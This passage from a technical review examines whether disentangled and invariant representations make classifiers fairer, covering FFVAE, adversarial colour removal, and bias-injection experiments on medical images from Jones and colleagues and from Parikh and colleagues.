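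*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* measures how often this happens, using 12,600 encoders trained without labels on seven sets of images. The encoders came from six methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE. The researchers treated each pair of factors in turn as the label and the sensitive attribute, and predicted the label from Z with an ensemble of decision trees trained on 10,000 labelled examples. They scored each classifier by

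unfairness = average over a of TV( P(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | A = a) )

where TV is the total variation distance. For yes-or-no predictions and two equally large groups, this score is half the demographic parity gap. Scores reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven image sets, which in that simple case would mean gaps of 30 to 50 points.

Encoders that separated the factors better, as measured by five of the six disentanglement scores tested, tended to give fairer predictions on every image set. More accurate predictions also tended to be fairer. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers compared each encoder with the five closest to it in accuracy. The link between disentanglement and fairness weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys.

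These results suggest a way to choose a fair encoder without knowing the sensitive attribute. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on many representations and picked the most accurate one, it was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. But this rule depends on the label and the sensitive attribute being independent. A perfect classifier then satisfies demographic parity, so accuracy and fairness improve together. When the label is more common in one group than another, accuracy and parity conflict, and the most accurate model may be less fair.

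### FFVAE on correlated shapes

Creager and colleagues built DSpritesUnfair, a harder version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. They trained FFVAE, which gives each sensitive attribute its own coordinate, with shape and size as the sensitive attributes. They then froze the encoder, dropped the relevant coordinates, and trained a small network to predict whether the shape was in the right half of the image, a label the encoder had not used in training.

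Creager and colleagues compared FFVAE with β-VAE, FactorVAE, a version of FFVAE without the disentanglement term, and an ordinary network trained on the images. β-VAE and FactorVAE have no coordinate reserved for shape, so they dropped the coordinate most correlated with it. They did not include an adversarial removal method such as LAFTR. FFVAE contains an adversary, but only to estimate total correlation. The experiments therefore show which kind of disentanglement works better, but not whether disentanglement works better than adversarial removal.

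Creager and colleagues tried many settings of each method and plotted accuracy against the parity gap, leaving out any result that another setting of the same method beat on both measures. When size was the sensitive attribute, every method was accurate and fair, because size was not correlated with position. When shape was the sensitive attribute, FFVAE closed almost the whole gap with little loss of accuracy, while the other methods narrowed it by no more than about 5 points. FFVAE also matched or beat the others almost everywhere when the groups were combinations of shape and size.

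The loss of accuracy can be small because parity requires few errors in this dataset. Under the published sampling formula, squares are more likely than other shapes to be on the right, by about 9 percentage points if the numbering of values starts at 1 and about 30 if it starts at 0. Squares make up at most about a fifth of the images, so a perfect classifier could reach parity by mislabelling only 2% to 4% of all images. FFVAE would have to give up more accuracy if the groups were equally large.

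Creager and colleagues also tested encoders trained on DSpritesUnfair on the original dSprites, where the factors are independent. They measured how well the code separated the factors with the mutual information gap, which is how much more the most informative coordinate reveals about a factor than the second most informative one does. Separation generally improved as α, the weight on predicting the sensitive attributes, increased, although training became unstable at some settings. This is evidence that the code can separate factors even when the training correlation disappears. They did not measure the parity gap on the balanced images, so the experiment does not test fairness after the shift.

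FFVAE's advantage was smaller on real data. In Communities and Crime, which contains statistics on 1,994 American neighbourhoods, the task was to predict violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, the income of Black residents and the share of residents who spoke little English. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, with heavy make-up as the label, neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every gap size, but for people recorded as neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its settings gave a small gap. *README* later reported smaller equalized odds gaps on CelebA for FFVAE than for β-VAE and FactorVAE, and still smaller gaps for its own three-part code.

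### When correlated factors stay tangled

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out what happens when two factors are correlated in the training images. Most of the models used the same six unsupervised methods as the earlier fairness study. For each set of images, Träuble and colleagues chose two factors, c₁ and c₂, and sampled them with probability proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

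where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ keeps the factors closer to a straight line and so makes the correlation stronger. In Shapes3D, which shows an object in a room, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle.

When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one coordinate for movement along the line and another for deviations from it, so both coordinates contained both factors. The table shows an entanglement score, which measures how hard a pair of factors is to separate. The figure in brackets is the median score for the uncorrelated pairs in the same images.

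| Images | Strong correlation (σ = 0.2) | Medium (σ = 0.4) | Weak (σ = 0.7) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The two correlated factors became more entangled in all three datasets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. When one factor was the label and the other was the sensitive attribute, unfairness also rose with the strength of the correlation.

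A model can handle new combinations of factors even if it has not separated those factors. Träuble and colleagues took one model trained on Shapes3D and gave it images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. The model reconstructed them well, and the new images' codes extended the pattern formed by the training images, but the two coordinates still mixed size and angle. Good reconstruction in a new population is therefore weak evidence that dropping a coordinate would remove the sensitive attribute.

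A few labels can remove much of the entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors from them, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score for the correlated pair in Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the medium one. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15, about twice the level of the other pairs. The linear regression can fail when the two factors are spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor has no natural order, which matters for fairness because race has none. A nonlinear regression can help in such cases.

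Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better. It often separated the factors perfectly, whatever the correlation, and sometimes reduced the unfairness score to zero. But such pairs are rarely available for people's sensitive attributes.

### Reversing the correlation at test time

Funke and colleagues judged encoders by their accuracy when the correlation changed. They compared ordinary training with training that enforced either full or conditional independence between the blocks of the code. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, with parts covered. In training, the two digits usually matched, so a network could use a clear digit to guess a covered one. This shortcut failed when matching pairs became less common. Enforcing full independence also failed, but enforcing conditional independence kept accuracy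 nearly constant across test correlations.

In a simpler artificial task, models trained in the ordinary way lost the most performance when the training correlation was strong and the noise was moderate. With little noise, a model can do the task without relying on that correlation. An encoder can therefore look more robust on clean generated images than it would on blurred scans or incomplete records.

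Funke and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA, after sampling the photographs so that most men were smiling and most women were not. The ordinary model failed on 49% of the non-smiling men, compared with 25% under conditional independence. Overall accuracy could easily hide this difference. If both attributes are evenly split and their correlation is 0.8, non-smiling men make up 5% of the images, so the improvement would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.2 points. The fully independent code seemed to do well on photographs with the correlation reversed, but it did poorly on photographs like those in its training set.

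The conditional method requires the designer to know in advance which correlation the model should ignore. It also needs more computation with more attributes and more values per attribute, while the computation needed for full independence stays constant. But the conditional method doesn't need every label for every image. When Funke and colleagues removed some of the labels from CelebA, it still did better than the alternatives after the correlation changed.

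### Adversarial removal of colour

Adversarial removal has both succeeded and failed on images with planted correlations. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own average colour in the training images, with some random variation, and assigned the colours at random in the test images. They trained the encoder against a network that predicted colour, using gradient reversal and an extra term that rewarded uncertain colour predictions. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and confused 1s with 3s, whose training colours were similar shades of blue-green. The adversarially trained network was about as accurate as one trained and tested on greyscale digits, and slightly more accurate in most settings.

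Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, obtained the opposite result with CIFAR-10S, a modified collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They made 95% of the training images greyscale for five kinds of object and left 95% in colour for the other five. The test set contained every photograph in both colour and greyscale. They tried two adversarial methods, one that rewarded uncertain predictions of colour and the projection method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell. Compared with ordinary training, both methods made the classifier less accurate and its predictions more dependent on whether the image was in colour.

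The table compares ordinary training with each paper's most accurate adversarial method. For the animals and faces, the test images have the opposite bias to the training images.

| Task | Bias in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat (Kim and colleagues) | Bright dogs, dark cats | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Dog or cat (Kim and colleagues) | Dark dogs, bright cats | 66.5% | 87.3% |
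| Gender from faces (Kim and colleagues) | Women under 30, men 40 or over | 59.9% | 68.0% |
| Gender from faces (Kim and colleagues) | Women 40 or over, men under 30 | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Ten objects (Wang and colleagues) | Colour or greyscale, 95% to 5% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Ten objects (Wang and colleagues) | Two photograph collections, 95% to 5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |

The choice of adversarial method does not fully explain the difference. Both teams tested a loss that rewards uncertain predictions of the unwanted attribute. It raised accuracy from 75.0% to 85.3% in Kim and colleagues' first animal test but lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10S.

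Wang and colleagues suggest that features useful for recognising objects also reveal whether a photograph is in colour. They trained a classifier on colour photographs only, so it had no planted correlation to learn, but a linear probe fitted to its features still distinguished colour from greyscale images 82% of the time. An encoder may therefore have to discard features that help recognise objects in order to hide this difference. The object classes also overlap in their plots of the adversarial features. A digit, by contrast, can be identified from its shape alone.

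Kim and colleagues similarly attribute their smaller gains on faces to the fact that age and gender are not completely independent features of a face, so removing one can remove information about the other. Colour, by contrast, has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote, so ignoring it can only help.

The planted correlation creates a further problem, because removing all information about whether an image is in colour would have made Z nearly useless for the training task. In the CIFAR-10S training data, the five mostly coloured classes make up 95% of colour images and 5% of greyscale images. If Z had the same distribution for both kinds of image, the error rates on the two kinds would add up to at least 90 points in training, by the bound on errors under demographic parity. Wang and colleagues' encoder was far from removing all of this information, since a probe could still identify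 colour images 78.2% of the time, compared with 99.0% before adversarial training.

Kim and colleagues' digits raise the same issue. In their training images, each digit has its own average colour, so an encoder that recognises digits cannot remove all information about colour. Their network succeeded because it stopped using colour to recognise digits, which is closer to class-conditional invariance than to marginal invariance. Accuracy on recoloured digits measures this directly, but the adversary's failure to predict colour in the training images would not.

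Wang and colleagues did better by keeping information about colour. Their best model shared one set of features between colour and greyscale images, trained a separate output layer for each, and added the two layers' scores at test time. It reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10S. On CelebA, with each attribute reweighted to be equally common among men and women, its average precision was 76.3%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the adversarial method. Showing the rarer combinations more often in training did best on CelebA, at 77.6%. Both approaches are suitable only for someone who controls the final classifier.

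### Recent encoders

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested CAD-VAE against six other encoders. CAD-VAE adds a block for information shared by the label and the sensitive attribute. The table compares it with FFVAE. The odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, and both gaps are in percentage points.

| Label and sensitive attribute | CAD-VAE accuracy | CAD-VAE odds gap | CAD-VAE parity gap | FFVAE accuracy | FFVAE odds gap | FFVAE parity gap |
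|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; gender (CelebA) | 92.3% | 2.1 | 11.2 | 89.2% | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Over 35; gender (UTKFace) | 81.7% | 4.5 | 13.7 | 76.6% | 26.9 | 20.1 |
| Dog or cat; fur colour | 77.3% | 4.8 | 9.0 | 72.9% | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Digit; colour | 97.7% | 7.6 | 11.8 | 95.2% | 8.1 | 9.2 |

Of the seven encoders, CAD-VAE had the smallest odds gap on all four tasks, but it never had the smallest parity gap. Ma and colleagues had tuned every method for equalized odds, so this pattern is unsurprising. The comparison does not include an ordinary classifier, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy any of the encoders lost.

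Only the digit task included a deliberate shift between training and test data. In training, 70% of each digit's examples had its usual colour, while the test colours were evenly mixed. This shift is much milder than in Kim and colleagues' version, where every training digit had a colour close to its usual one. Ma and colleagues also gave the final classifier only the block for the label, z_Y, and not the shared block, z_R. Their results therefore don't show how fair a vendor's model would be if the vendor received both blocks.

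*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) presents DisCoVR, which splits a code into a part shared by all images and a part specific to a condition, such as wearing glasses. When the decoder received only the shared part, it drew red and blue digits in purple and added faint glasses to every CelebA face. The decoder evidently could not distinguish images that had originally included glasses from those that had not. Testing the shared part with a new probe would still give better evidence that the condition had been removed than the pictures do.

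Few of these studies compare removal and disentanglement on equal terms. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) does, using the same encoder and decoder for its own method, Ganin and colleagues' adversarial method, and Funke and colleagues' conditional method.

### From generated images to people

The scores used in these experiments require the true value of every factor. No hospital or bank has all these values for its patients or customers. Such an institution can check whether a code reveals recorded attributes, such as sex and age, but not whether the code separates the other factors that distinguish people.

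It is also unclear what separation should mean for people. An experimenter can decide that colour is irrelevant to a digit, but information about a person can be both sensitive and relevant. Wang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. That work suggests the applicant is a woman, but the bank also needs to know about it to judge the application. Data alone cannot determine how much of that information belongs to the applicant's sex and how much to her ability to repay, so someone has to decide which uses of it are acceptable before an encoder can separate the two.

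The shifts introduced in these experiments are also simpler than most real ones. They change how often combinations of factors occur, but a heart shape on the left of the image looks the same before and after. In a new hospital, the distribution of inputs given the label and sensitive attribute, P(X | Y, A), can change along with the correlation between Y and A. If an encoder fails on generated images, there is little reason to expect it to be robust in a hospital, but success on them is evidence of robustness to only one kind of shift.

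Funke and colleagues' testing method can still be used on real records, because it requires only the label and the sensitive attribute. A hospital could resample its test patients so that sex and diagnosis are uncorrelated, then count errors separately for sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men. If the smallest group has only a few dozen patients, its error rate will be uncertain no matter how many records the hospital has.

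## Experiments that inject a known bias or shift into real data

A researcher can take real medical images or census records, damage the training data for one group in a known way, and leave the test data intact. If a model then performs worse for that group than one trained on the undamaged data, the damage is the cause. Jones and colleagues used this method to find where invariance improves accuracy. Parikh and colleagues also altered real data, but to test how invariance affects fairness when one group has a higher prevalence than the other.

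### Three sources of bias

Jones and colleagues separate a patient's actual condition, D, from the recorded label Y, which may be wrong. They also divide an input X into disease features X_D, which the condition causes, and group features X_A, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to X_D and the colour of the surrounding skin to X_A. They call a population unbiased if the group features add nothing to a prediction once the disease features are known:

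P(Y | X_D, X_A) = P(Y | X_D)

Three kinds of disparity between groups can break this condition. For each, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical case in which a model should ignore the disparity and another in which it should use it.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | A model should ignore it | A model should use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks, P(X_D given D and A) | Referral rules send patients in one region for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs |
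| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(D given A) | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common disease appears in each racial group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
| Annotation | How people or software assign labels, P(Y given D and A) | Software that reads radiology reports labels English ones more accurately than Spanish ones | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis |

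The two cases in each row can produce identical data, so no statistical test on the training set can distinguish them. *No Fair Lunch* suggests asking whether the disparity would still exist where the model will be used. Alzheimer's disease will also be more common among older patients at the next hospital, so an encoder that hides age would discard a real risk factor. The mistakes software makes on Spanish reports are unrelated to illness, and a model that learns them will misdiagnose people.

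A disparity is a difference between groups within one dataset. It becomes a shift when a model trained on that dataset is used on a population without the disparity. Training on altered data and testing on unaltered data therefore introduces both a bias and a shift.

### Why invariance cannot help on an unchanged population

Zemel and colleagues wanted an encoding that removes group membership and keeps all other information. Jones and colleagues express each of these two goals as a condition. Z_fair denotes a marginally invariant representation, and Z_ord denotes the one that ordinary training produces.

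- Z_fair is **effective** if it removes something: in the training population I(A; Z_ord) > 0, while I(A; Z_fair) = 0.
- Z_fair is **harmless** if it loses nothing useful: in the test population I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X).

They assume that ordinary training uses the features that help predict Y and ignores the rest. Under this assumption, they prove in five steps that no representation can be both effective and harmless on one unchanged population.

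1. Z_fair contains no information about A, so it cannot depend on X_A. It must be a function of X_D alone.
2. If the training population is unbiased, X_A doesn't help predict Y, so ordinary training ignores it and Z_ord contains no information about A either.
3. An effective Z_fair removes group information that Z_ord contains. By step 2, the training population must then be biased.
4. The information in the input splits into two parts, I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_A | X_D). Since Z_fair is computed from X_D, it can contain at most the first part. To be harmless it needs the second part to be zero, which means that the test population is unbiased.
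5. One population cannot be both biased and unbiased, so if the training and test populations match, Z_fair fails at least one condition.

Invariance can therefore pay off in accuracy only when the training data contain a bias that the test population lacks.

### What the proof takes for granted

Step 2 has a gap, because disease features can themselves carry information about the group. Suppose an image shows perfectly whether a patient is sick, the two groups are equally large, and 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are sick. Group features add nothing to the prediction, so the population counts as unbiased. Yet a probe that receives only the disease features is right about the group 60% of the time if it guesses group 0 for sick patients and group 1 for healthy ones. Ordinary training therefore encodes group information here without using X_A.

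Step 1 is also too strict, since an encoder can use group features to cancel a group difference. Suppose half of each group is sick, and a scanner gives a reading of D in group 0 and D + 1 in group 1, where D is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The population is biased because a reading of 1 means "sick" in group 0 and "healthy" in group 1. If the group can also be identified from the image, an encoder can subtract 1 from the readings in group 1. Its output is then D, which is independent of A and keeps all the information about disease.

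The same conclusion follows without dividing X into parts. Suppose ordinary training keeps only the best prediction, P(Y = 1 | X), and that Z_fair is harmless. The best prediction can then be calculated from Z_fair, and since Z_fair is independent of A, the prediction is too. Ordinary training therefore encodes no information about the group that enforcing invariance could remove.

Real networks retain much more information than the best prediction requires. Parikh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) in chest X-rays. Their published counts imply that about 34% of the women's images and 31% of the men's were positive, so the difference in prevalence made sex only weakly predictive of the label. A probe still recovered sex from the network's features with an AUC of 0.961. Removing some of this extra information need not reduce accuracy.

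Without these assumptions, we can say only that restricting the encoder cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on an unchanged population when data is unlimited. With little data, a restriction might raise accuracy by keeping the network from fitting noise. Jones and colleagues accept this but doubt that it matters for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets, though one of their own datasets has only 420 images.

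The theorem also does not quantify the loss, which may be tiny. It concerns accuracy, so it is not an argument against an organisation that wants equal approval rates for their own sake and accepts lower accuracy.

### How easily an image reveals the group

Whether a model learns a bias against one group depends on whether it can recognise that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from the identity

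P(Y | x) = Σ over a of P(Y | x, a) · P(a | x)

The last factor is subgroup separability, or how easily a person's group can be predicted from their image. If the probability of group membership given the image is close to 0 or 1 for every image, a network can learn a separate rule for each group. If images contain no information about the group, the network applies the average of the groups' rules to everyone.

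Suppose doctors label group 0 correctly but miss a quarter of the sick patients in group 1, and an image indicates a 60% chance of disease. In the training data, such images are labelled positive 60% of the time in group 0 and 45% of the time in group 1, so a network that can tell the groups apart will classify the patient as sick in group 0 and healthy in group 1. If the groups are equally large and the network can't tell them apart, it will estimate 52.5% for both patients and classify both as sick, because the correct labels from group 0 raise the estimate for group 1.

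Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker measured separability by training networks to predict the group and averaging their AUC on test images over ten runs. In the table, group 1 is women, non-white patients, patients aged 60 or over, or patients with darker skin. HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain skin images, PAPILA photographs of the back of the eye, and CheXpert and MIMIC chest X-rays.

| Dataset and attribute | Separability (AUC) | Images | Positive, group 0 | Positive, group 1 |
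|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, sex | 0.642 | 420 | 24.0% | 19.0% |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.723 | 9,958 | 16.8% | 11.6% |
| HAM10000, age | 0.803 | 9,958 | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| PAPILA, age | 0.812 | 420 | 6.5% | 30.4% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.891 | 16,012 | 14.9% | 10.3% |
| CheXpert, age | 0.920 | 127,118 | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC, age | 0.930 | 183,207 | 58.1% | 74.9% |
| CheXpert, race | 0.936 | 127,118 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
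| MIMIC, race | 0.951 | 183,207 | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.980 | 127,118 | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| MIMIC, sex | 0.986 | 183,207 | 70.8% | 67.1% |

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker then relabelled a random 25% of the positive training images in group 1 as negative, trained ordinary networks, and tested them on clean labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more for group 1 as separability rose. Group 0 was mostly unaffected, except when MIMIC was split by sex, where accuracy for men also fell significantly. They think the network had learned separate rules for men and women, leaving less data for each.

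They also froze each network and retrained its last layer to predict the group. In networks trained on the damaged labels, the amount of group information rose with separability. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant link.

### Planting each bias in medical images

Jones and colleagues used the same eleven pairs of dataset and attribute to test invariance. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three damaged versions of each training set, always altering half of the positive cases in group 1:

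- For a presentation disparity, they made the images less sharp.
- For a prevalence disparity, they deleted the images.
- For an annotation disparity, they relabelled the images as negative.

They compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, the class-conditional CFAIR and the one that Kim, Kim and colleagues had used on coloured digits. They trained each of the three methods five times on each of four versions of the data for each of eleven pairs, which made 660 training runs. They then measured how much each adversarial method's accuracy differed from that of ordinary training on unaltered test images, separately for each group.

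With undamaged training data, the marginal method was never clearly better than ordinary training for either group, as the theorem predicts. It lost the most accuracy where separability was low. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is only faintly visible in an image, the signs of group and disease are harder to tell apart, so the encoder discards both.

With damaged training data, invariance helped group 1 under presentation disparities, but only where separability was high, and it brought little benefit under the other two biases. Pooled over all three biases, its advantage over ordinary training rose significantly with separability. At high separability, group 1 gained and group 0 lost nothing. At low separability, both groups did substantially worse than under ordinary training. CFAIR showed the same pattern. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical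 Dataset Biases*, report the same association from three runs per bias.

*No Fair Lunch* had led readers to expect nearly the opposite. It listed invariant representations among the remedies for unfair prevalence disparities, but said it was unclear whether presentation disparities could be fixed without better data. It also offered a hidden presentation disparity as a reason why adversarial training had failed on CIFAR-10S, a dataset in which some photographs are greyscale.

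The design of the injected bias may explain the reversal. Only sick patients in group 1 had blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. A network could use blur as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and an adversary trained to predict the group would penalise that shortcut. Deleting or relabelling images leaves no such mark. A real presentation disparity might not leave one either. If one group reaches the clinic later, its tumours are larger, and tumour size is necessary for diagnosis.

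The weak result for annotation disparities is more puzzling. With half of the sick women in CheXpert relabelled, a clear case of disease has a positive label about 50% of the time for a woman and nearly always for a man. A network that could not tell men from women would estimate about 80% for both and diagnose both correctly. Invariance should therefore have corrected the diagnoses for women, unless the encoders still retained information about sex. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the adversary's accuracy was no higher than the approximate share of the groups, but Elazar and Goldberg found with tweets that an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

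Parikh and colleagues give a reason to suspect this. They trained two adversarial encoders on CheXpert, one marginal and one class-conditional, at eight adversary strengths with five runs each. Probes could still recover sex from both, with an average AUC of about 0.95. They used a different network from Jones and colleagues and a simpler adversarial loss, so the result may not apply to Jones and colleagues' encoders. But nobody has shown that those encoders hid sex any better.

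The link with separability could equally reflect dataset size, image type or the prevalence of positives. The six pairs above 0.9 are all chest X-rays from two large datasets in which most images are positive, while the five below 0.9 come from much smaller sets of skin or eye images in which positives are a minority.

The same planted bias also varies widely in strength between datasets because prevalence differs. Relabelling half of the sick women corrupts the labels of 46% of women's images in CheXpert but only 6% in HAM10000. Deleting that half instead lowers prevalence among women from 91% to 84% in CheXpert and from 67% to 50% in MIMIC.

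The groups also differed before the data were altered. In PAPILA, 6.5% of younger patients and 30.4% of older patients have the disease. If a method's predictions satisfied demographic parity on those data, its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 23.9 percentage points. That difference in prevalence may explain some of the losses at low separability.

### Skewing the mix of patients

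Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, changed which patients appeared in the training data without altering images or labels. They used linear programming to select training sets with exact quotas for sex and age from 35,884 skin lesion images. They trained a new model on each mix and tested every model on a balanced set. The fairness gaps could therefore change with the training mix, whereas a fixed model keeps its gaps when only the group mix changes.

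The study compared an ordinary network with an adversarial one and a "reinforcing" one, trained to predict the patient's sex or age as well as the diagnosis. When the training data were balanced or mostly female, both alternatives narrowed or closed the performance gap between men and women. When the data were mostly male, neither helped much, and the models still did better for men. The youngest patients always had the best results, whatever the training mix.

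The reinforcing network serves as a control because it is trained to keep the information that the adversarial network is trained to remove. It still narrowed the gaps under the same conditions, so some of the benefit that experimenters attribute to invariance may come simply from training a network on a second task.

### Invariance when prevalences differ at test time too

Parikh and colleagues treated differences in prevalence as real and studied how invariance affects predictions. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The sensitive attribute was sex in most of them, race in COMPAS, and the neighbourhood's share of Black residents in Communities and Crime.

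They created four conditions for the tabular data. One kept the natural prevalences, one made them equal, and the other two deleted 50% or 75% of the positive cases in the group that already had fewer. They relied mainly on fair normalizing flows, in a marginal and a class-conditional version, because adversarial encoders had failed to hide sex in their X-rays. They did 1,800 training runs on the tabular data and another 60 on the X-rays, where they compared the flows with an MMD penalty and an adversarial method.

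The table gives averages over three runs after the 50% deletion in both training and test data. Each cell lists results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. A gap of 0.30 is 30 percentage points. The odds gap appears to be the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, since that definition fits the study's other figures for the Dutch census.

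| Task | AUC | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Taiwan (credit default) | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
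| Chest X-ray (edema) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Chest X-ray (enlarged heart) | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch census. After the deletion, 20% of women and 62% of men had a high-level occupation. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. The published figures imply that the marginal model wrongly assigned a high-level occupation to about half of the women without one and about a fifth of the men without one. Class-conditional invariance left the parity gap at 0.27, reduced the odds gap to 0.03 and lowered the AUC by only 0.01.

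Marginal invariance sometimes widened the odds gap, but it narrowed the gap in COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. On the X-rays it also reduced accuracy by almost nothing, probably because the groups' prevalences were closer together (about 21% and 31% for edema) and information about sex was removed less completely. Probes still recovered sex from those representations with an AUC of about 0.63.

Marginal invariance reduced the odds gap for edema from 0.10 to 0.02 at a middle setting, but only to 0.05 at the strongest. Parikh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training encodes more group information than necessary, and that removing the excess can help even though removing all group information does harm. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from invariance because the encoders in those studies never achieved it.

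Class-conditional invariance had the smallest odds gap on every task except Communities and Crime, where it raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. That dataset has only 400 test records, with few positives in one group, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs.

The study's appendix weakens the case for the class-conditional method. It lists individual runs with much larger odds gaps than the averages above. The gaps are 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, compared with an average of 0.08, and 0.12 on COMPAS, compared with 0.04. The AUCs also differ, so the two sets of figures may come from different settings. By the appendix's figures, the method would have been worse than ordinary training on Adult and only slightly better on COMPAS.

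The comparison also depends on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose each model's cut-off by maximising the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance had a wider odds gap than ordinary training only on the Dutch census. On Adult, its gap was 0.06, compared with 0.39 for ordinary training, but this was largely because it predicted a high income for hardly anyone.

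Both kinds of invariance made predicted probabilities less reliable for comparing groups. For edema, average prediction error differed between the sexes by 0.01 under ordinary training, 0.07 with class-conditional invariance and 0.10 with marginal invariance. With marginal invariance, the model overestimated women's risk and underestimated men's.

An organisation that controls the final model can equalise the distribution of the final score instead of the whole representation, and so reach parity with a smaller loss of AUC. On the Dutch census, equalising the score reduced the parity gap to 0.01 with an AUC of 0.81, whereas equalising the whole representation lowered the AUC to 0.71.

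### Moving the models to new prevalences

In the study's experiments so far, the training and test data matched. In a separate test on tabular data, Parikh and colleagues trained on groups with equal prevalence, then deleted increasing numbers of positive cases from one group in the test data. The marginal method's parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-conditional method's odds gap changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03.

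Both results match the theory of prevalence shift and show that the pattern still holds when encoders are only approximately invariant. They are weaker evidence for choosing class-conditional invariance, because an ordinary model's odds gap is also stable under this kind of shift.

The class-conditional method lost parity faster than the marginal one, and its gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. The theory predicts this faster loss for the more accurate of two models. Neither encoder would be reliable for someone who must keep selection rates equal as the population changes.

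### The same deletion with two meanings

Both studies deleted half of the positive cases in one group, which in CheXpert was women. Jones and colleagues restored the missing cases in the test data. They treat the deletion as a flaw in data collection, such as a clinic that some patients can't reach, and a good model should ignore it. In the main comparison by Parikh and colleagues, the cases are also missing from the test data, so the deletion represents a disease that is truly rarer in one group, and a good model should reflect that difference.

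This explains much of the difference in tone between the two papers. Jones and colleagues conclude that invariance is futile on an unchanged population but may be worth trying against a known bias that will disappear. Parikh and colleagues call invariance neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness, and see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance. The papers also use different measures. Jones and colleagues report each group's accuracy, so a method that equalised error rates but slightly reduced accuracy would count as a failure in their charts.

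The studies disagree more directly about class-conditional invariance, which did no better than marginal invariance in Jones and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because they set the adversary's weight to 0.05 for CFAIR, the class-conditional method, and 1.0 for the marginal method. The planted annotation bias may also have contributed, because CFAIR relies on correct labels. After half of the sick women in CheXpert are relabelled as healthy, about 84% of the women with a negative label are actually sick. Class-conditional training would then push these women's representations to match those of healthy men.

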